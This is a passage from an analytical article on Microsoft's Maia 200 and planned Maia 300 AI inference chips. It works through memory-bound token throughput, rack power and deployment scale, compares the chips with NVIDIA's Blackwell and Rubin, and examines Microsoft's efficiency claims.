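According to Peddie, Microsoft intends to process prompts and generate answers on separate groups of chips, because the first job depends on arithmetic and the second on memory. One group processes the prompt and sends the attention cache over this network to another group, which generates the answer. A service for long documents can use more chips for prompts, and a chat service can use more for answers. If hardware fails, the scheduler can use spare chips in another rack.

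### Is a sevenfold gain plausible?

Microsoft claims that a full Maia 300 rack will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. The new rack holds twice as many chips, so each chip would produce up to about 3.5 times as many tokens.

Memory could account for most of that. Take again the 200-billion-weight model, with 100 GB of weights and a 0.94 GB cache for each user. Maia 200 could serve about 120 such users at 31 milliseconds a token, or about 4,000 tokens a second in total. On Maia 300 there is room for 200 users:

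(288 GB − 100 GB) ÷ 0.94 GB = 200 users

288 GB ÷ 18 TB/s = 16 milliseconds per token

200 ÷ 0.016 seconds = 12,500 tokens a second

That is 3.1 times as many as Maia 200, without relying on faster arithmetic or smaller number formats. The calculation uses peak rates for both chips, but it shows that the claim is reasonable for long conversations. Work limited by arithmetic speed should gain much less. Peddie puts the increase in computing speed at up to 36%. That is presumably per chip, because if it were per rack, a rack with twice as many chips would contain slower ones.

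The power figures are also consistent with this. A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts, and Microsoft claims more than 2.5 times Maia 200's performance per watt. Seven times the output at 2.5 times the efficiency takes 2.8 times the power, which implies about 60 kilowatts for a Maia 200 rack, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. That is plausible for a 750-watt chip plus its share of the rack's processors, switches and cooling. The Maia 300 figures are Microsoft's projections, as the chip has yet to enter service.

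### A million chips in 2027

Microsoft intends Maia chips to handle most of the AI work behind Copilot and its other products, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon*. Deutscher adds that this will happen "over time", but Microsoft has set no date. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) reports that the company could deploy more than a million Maia 300s in 2027 for internal AI services.

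The rack's power draw offers a way to check that number against Microsoft's plan for several gigawatts of Maia chips:

167 kW ÷ 96 chips ≈ 1.7 kW per chip

1,000,000 chips × 1.7 kW ≈ 1.7 GW

A million chips would fill about 10,400 racks. Cooling and other losses in the buildings could raise the total from 1.7 gigawatts to around two. That roughly agrees with "several gigawatts", though the phrase suggests more than a million chips eventually. Microsoft has said only that the expansion starts in 2027, so the additional chips could come later.

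Cooling may limit where Microsoft can put the racks. Liquid removes more than 80% of the heat, and air removes the rest. In older data centres without a water supply for the racks, operators can add a heat-exchanger unit, which should let Microsoft use more of its existing buildings.

The supply of chips is a bigger uncertainty. A million Maia 300s would need four million computing chiplets and eight million stacks of HBM4, and NVIDIA and others want the same memory and production lines. Before the launch, The Information reported that Microsoft was negotiating with TSMC for enough capacity to make over 300,000 Maia 300s for delivery in 2027, and that it ultimately wanted more than a million. At 300,000 chips, the deployment would draw about half a gigawatt. Microsoft may have secured more capacity since then, but Reuters' word "potentially" leaves room for a much smaller number. Even 300,000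 would be a large order for Microsoft, whose executives still described hundreds of thousands of chips a year as an eventual goal in July 2025.

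## How does Maia compare with NVIDIA's chips?

Maia 200's specifications roughly match those of the B200, the main chip of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, at a lower power rating. But it came out more than a year after the B200, when NVIDIA was already selling the B300, an upgraded Blackwell with faster FP4 arithmetic and more memory. Maia 300 will compete with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

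| | Maia 200 | B200 | B300 | Maia 300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, dense (petaFLOPS) | 10.1 | 10 | 15 | up to 13.8 | 35 |
| FP8, dense (petaFLOPS) | 5.1 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| High-bandwidth memory (GB) | 216 | 186 | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 22 |
| Power rating (W) | 750 | 1,200 | 1,400 | about 1,000 | – |
| Arrival | January 2026 | late 2024 | 2025 | 2027 (planned) | 2026 |

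"Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. NVIDIA often advertises a "sparse" rate, which can be twice as high. Its hardware can skip multiplications by zero, but only if the zeros follow a regular pattern, such as two in every group of four weights. Developers have to force most models into that pattern, which can make the answers worse. Maia's figures are dense, so comparing them with NVIDIA's sparse ones would make Maia look half as fast as it is. For example, heise cites 20 petaFLOPS in FP4 "with sparsity" for NVIDIA's GB200, equivalent to 10 petaFLOPS dense. That figure and the 1.2 kilowatts listed with it are for one B200, but a full GB200 contains two.

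3DTested's *Microsoft introduces newest in-house AI chip* lists the B300's arithmetic rates and memory size. Maia 300's FP4 rate is an estimate based on Peddie's reported gain of up to 36% over Maia 200. The 1,000-watt figure comes from Schilling's *Microsoft Maia 300* (2026) and is consistent with Peddie's statement that the chip has roughly twice Maia 200's memory bandwidth per watt.

At launch, Microsoft published a table comparing Maia 200 with Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's TPU v7, but not with any NVIDIA chip. In the table, which heise reprints, Maia 200 has four times Trainium 3's FP4 rate and a 10% higher FP8 rate than the TPU. The TPU has slightly faster memory and nearly twice Maia 200's BF16 rate. heise calls the comparison with Trainium 3 imprecise because Amazon designed that chip mainly for training.

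### Did Braga fall well short of Blackwell?

The Information's sources predicted in June 2025 that Maia 200 would fall well short of NVIDIA's Blackwell in performance. Public accounts of the forecast don't specify a measure of performance, and whether the forecast was right depends heavily on which measure the sources meant.

The forecast was wrong about how Maia 200's peak arithmetic speed would compare with that of the B200, the Blackwell chip already on sale at the time. Maia 200 matches the B200 in both FP4 and FP8. It also matches the B300 in FP8 but is a third slower in FP4.

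Memory also gives the forecast little support. Maia 200 has 16% more memory than the B200 but reads it 12% more slowly. That bandwidth gap is small, though it matters more for generating text than a similar gap in arithmetic would. The B300 has the same bandwidth as the B200 and a third more memory than Maia 200.

The forecast was right about training. Training adjusts each weight by tiny amounts, which are easily lost in rounding, so developers do much of the work in formats with more bits. In BF16, one such format, Maia 200 reaches 1.27 petaFLOPS, about half the B300's 2.5. Microsoft is not trying to compete on training, but it said its in-house AI team planned to use Maia 200 to help train models by generating synthetic data and by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, so Maia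 can do that part while GPUs update the weights.

Maia 200 was also late. Blackwell had been out for over a year when the first Maia machines began running in Iowa. If Microsoft had kept to its 2025 date, Maia 200 would have launched at about the same time as the B300, rather than only months before Rubin.

The forecast was too pessimistic about the finished chip's specifications. But it may have been about speed on real models, which the table doesn't cover, or it may have been accurate in June 2025 and become outdated after later fixes.

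### Efficiency on paper

Maia 200's clearest advantage is in what it does with each watt:

Maia 200: 10.1 petaFLOPS ÷ 750 W ≈ 13.5 trillion FP4 operations a second per watt

B200: 10 petaFLOPS ÷ 1,200 W ≈ 8.3 trillion

Maia 200: 7 TB/s ÷ 750 W ≈ 9.3 GB/s of memory bandwidth per watt

B200: 8 TB/s ÷ 1,200 W ≈ 6.7 GB/s

The lead is about 60% in arithmetic and 40% in bandwidth. Part of it probably comes from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, since Blackwell uses an older one.

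However, the two power ratings may not cover the same parts. Microsoft's 750 watts is for the "SoC", or system on a chip, which could mean the processor die without the memory stacks beside it. If the rating leaves out the memory, the calculation makes Maia look better than it should. If it includes the network ports, the calculation may make Maia look slightly worse than it should, because NVIDIA's systems use separate network cards to connect racks.

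Maia 200's efficiency lead depends heavily on which power ratings are compared. At the 880 watts listed in heise's table, Maia 200 has 8 GB/s of bandwidth per watt. NVIDIA also sells a version of the B200 for eight-GPU servers, which it rates at about 9 petaFLOPS and 1,000 watts. That version matches Maia 200's bandwidth per watt and reduces its lead in arithmetic per watt to under 30%. Power ratings are also upper limits, and GPUs often draw much less while they wait for memory. Maia 200 is probably more efficient for inference, but specifications alone aren't enough to determine by how much.

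### Maia 300 against Rubin

Maia 300 is much closer to Rubin in memory than in arithmetic. The two chips have the same memory capacity, and Deutscher puts Maia 300's bandwidth about 20% below Rubin's. In FP4, Maia 300 would reach about 40% of Rubin's dense rate and be slightly slower than the B300, which came out two years earlier. NVIDIA also advertises 50 petaFLOPS for Rubin in inference, but that rate relies on hardware compression, so the table uses NVIDIA's rating for training.

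Rubin's faster arithmetic matters less than it appears to when the chips are generating answers. If each chip held the model from the earlier examples, with 200 billion weights in FP4, and the rest of its memory were filled by users' long conversations, Maia 300 would take 16 milliseconds to read its whole memory for the next token and Rubin would take 13. The multiplications for 200 users would take Maia 300 about 6 milliseconds, and it can do them while it reads. Rubin's extra arithmetic speed would therefore mostly go unused, and its lead would be about 20%.

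At peak rates, Maia 300 would take 0.29 seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt, and Rubin would take 0.11. The difference would matter for a service that takes in long documents and returns short answers, and Microsoft would need more Maia chips to make up for it.

### Microsoft's claims about cost and power

Microsoft has made three claims that bear on NVIDIA, and none comes with enough detail for an outsider to check it.

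At the launch, Microsoft said Maia 200 delivered 30% better performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today". It did not name that hardware, and news outlets read the phrase differently. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s next-gen Maia 200 chip promises massive performance boost for AI workloads* (2026) and 3DTested took it to mean the original Maia chip. An NVIDIA GPU is the more likely baseline given the wording, because Maia 100 dated from 2023 and Microsoft hardly used it, while the company already had Blackwell systems in its data centres.

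Microsoft also did not say which model it ran, how fast the model responded, how many users shared each chip, or which costs it counted. The choice of costs could change the result considerably. A 30% gain in performance per dollar means that each token costs 23% less. With NVIDIA's gross margin at around 75%, a company that makes an equally fast chip for itself might hope to save more than that, but it still has to pay for servers, buildings and electricity. If the 30% figure leaves out development spending, the true saving is less than 23%.

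The second claim, from October 2026, is about electricity use. According to The Straits Times, Maia 200 delivers up to 1.7 times the output per watt of "leading GPU-based systems" for AI features in Teams and Copilot. Chiappetta adds Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, and specifies that output is measured in tokens. Neither account specifies the GPU, model, response speed or batch size. "Up to" suggests that 1.7 is the best of several results, and Microsoft chose which features to include.

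The figure is a little above the 1.6 that the power ratings imply for FP4 arithmetic, so it isn't outlandish. To reach it, Maia would have to achieve at least as large a share of its rated performance as the GPU does when generating tokens. That could happen if Microsoft's engineers carefully tuned Copilot's models for Maia, but the benefit to Microsoft would not carry over to a customer with a different model.

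Microsoft estimates 40% more tokens per megawatt for Maia 300 than for "leading GPU-based systems". Deutscher thinks this likely refers to NVIDIA, but the coverage again names no product, model, response speed or batch size.

Microsoft's numbers do contain a clue about the baseline. The company says Maia 300 will have more than 2.5 times Maia 200's performance per watt. If Maia 200 is already 1.7 times as efficient as the leading GPUs, Maia 300 should be over four times as efficient as those same GPUs:

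1.7 × 2.5 ≈ 4.3

Microsoft claims that Maia 300 is only 1.4 times as efficient as the GPUs it was compared with. Either the workloads are very different, or those GPUs are about three times as efficient as the ones in the Maia 200 comparison. The second explanation would fit if Microsoft compared Maia 200 with Blackwell or something older, and Maia 300 with Rubin. In that case, the 40% advantage is the more impressive claim, despite being the smaller number.

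### Why response speed matters so much

According to InfoQ, practitioners have questioned the tokens-per-watt claim in the October announcement. Whatever their objections, one weakness of the measure is that the same chip can score very differently depending on how it is used. In the earlier example, a Maia 200 produces at most 70 tokens a second when serving one user and about 4,000 when serving 120, at the same power rating.

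Maia 200's advantage over NVIDIA's B200 in tokens per watt depends on how quickly a service must deliver each token. With the same 200-billion-weight model loaded, a B200 has enough memory left for about 90 long conversations and takes 23 milliseconds to generate a token for each of them. Maia 200 has room for 120 but takes 31 milliseconds. If users will accept 31 milliseconds, each chip can produce about 4,000 tokens a second, and Maia produces around 60% more tokens per watt because its power rating is lower. If the service must deliver a token every 23 milliseconds, Maia can handle only about 67 conversations, and its lead per watt falls to 17%.

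Both results are correct, and a company could advertise either one. Dighe and Levin similarly describe inference efficiency as a curve in their account of Maia 200, and say the right balance depends on the speed and volume an application needs. Microsoft gives a single number in its headline claims and doesn't specify where on the curve it lies.

### Independent tests

NVIDIA's chips have been through public tests of this kind. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced an open benchmark from SemiAnalysis in October 2025, three months before Maia 200's launch. It covered NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 (a rack of 72 B200s) and AMD's MI355X, and ran models including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 70B. The benchmark reports tokens per megawatt and cost per million tokens alongside the speed each user gets. Microsoft's claims lack this information. SemiAnalysis later said it would add Google's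 TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium 3.

No independent test of a Maia chip appears to be public. Outsiders would struggle to run one because Microsoft does not sell the chip. At the Hot Chips conference, Microsoft presented its own measurements of separate operations. For instance, ServeTheHome reports an effective peak of 1.65 petaFLOPS on attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Engineers can use such results to judge the design, but not to determine how many tokens a complete model produces.

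NVIDIA's chips can also perform far below their specifications. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give the example of GLM-5, an open Chinese model, running on a server with eight B200s. The server reads about 21 GB of weights for each token and has a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, so a single user could in theory get about 3,000 tokens a second. In practice, GPUs are far slower because they run a model as a long series of small programs, which take time to start and synchronise.

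Maia 200's hardware queues could avoid some of that delay, so it might do better here than its bandwidth suggests. Eight Maia 200s would have a lower theoretical limit, about 2,700 tokens a second, but could conceivably get closer to it. Only a test on a full model would show whether they would.

### What the specifications leave out

Large models run on groups of chips, and NVIDIA has an advantage in how it connects them. In the GB200 NVL72, each B200 can send 900 gigabytes a second to any of the other 71. A Maia 200 can send only 400 gigabytes a second to chips outside its own tray, which is a drawback for a mixture-of-experts model that spreads its parts over dozens of chips. Maia 300's switched rack seems meant to fix this.

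NVIDIA's software is harder to match than its hardware. Developers have written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, since 2007, and new models usually run on NVIDIA's chips on the day of release. Chen and colleagues observe that programs for running models improve continually, so a GPU's results from last year may understate its current speed. Many companies and volunteers help improve these programs for NVIDIA's chips, while Microsoft has to do most of that work for Maia.

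A GPU is also more flexible. Microsoft can use it for training one month and inference the next, or rent it to a customer whose software already runs on it. If demand for Copilot is weaker than expected, Maia chips have fewer other uses. Shrout describes Maia 200 as one option among several rather than a general replacement for GPUs, and expects Azure to keep offering NVIDIA and AMD hardware.

NVIDIA sells to any buyer that export rules allow, while Microsoft runs Maia only in its own data centres. A company that tunes its models for Maia therefore has less freedom to switch clouds or buy its own servers than one that builds its product on NVIDIA's chips. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE at the launch that customer adoption would matter more than specifications. He added that Microsoft's next challenge was to release a new chip every year, as NVIDIA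 does.
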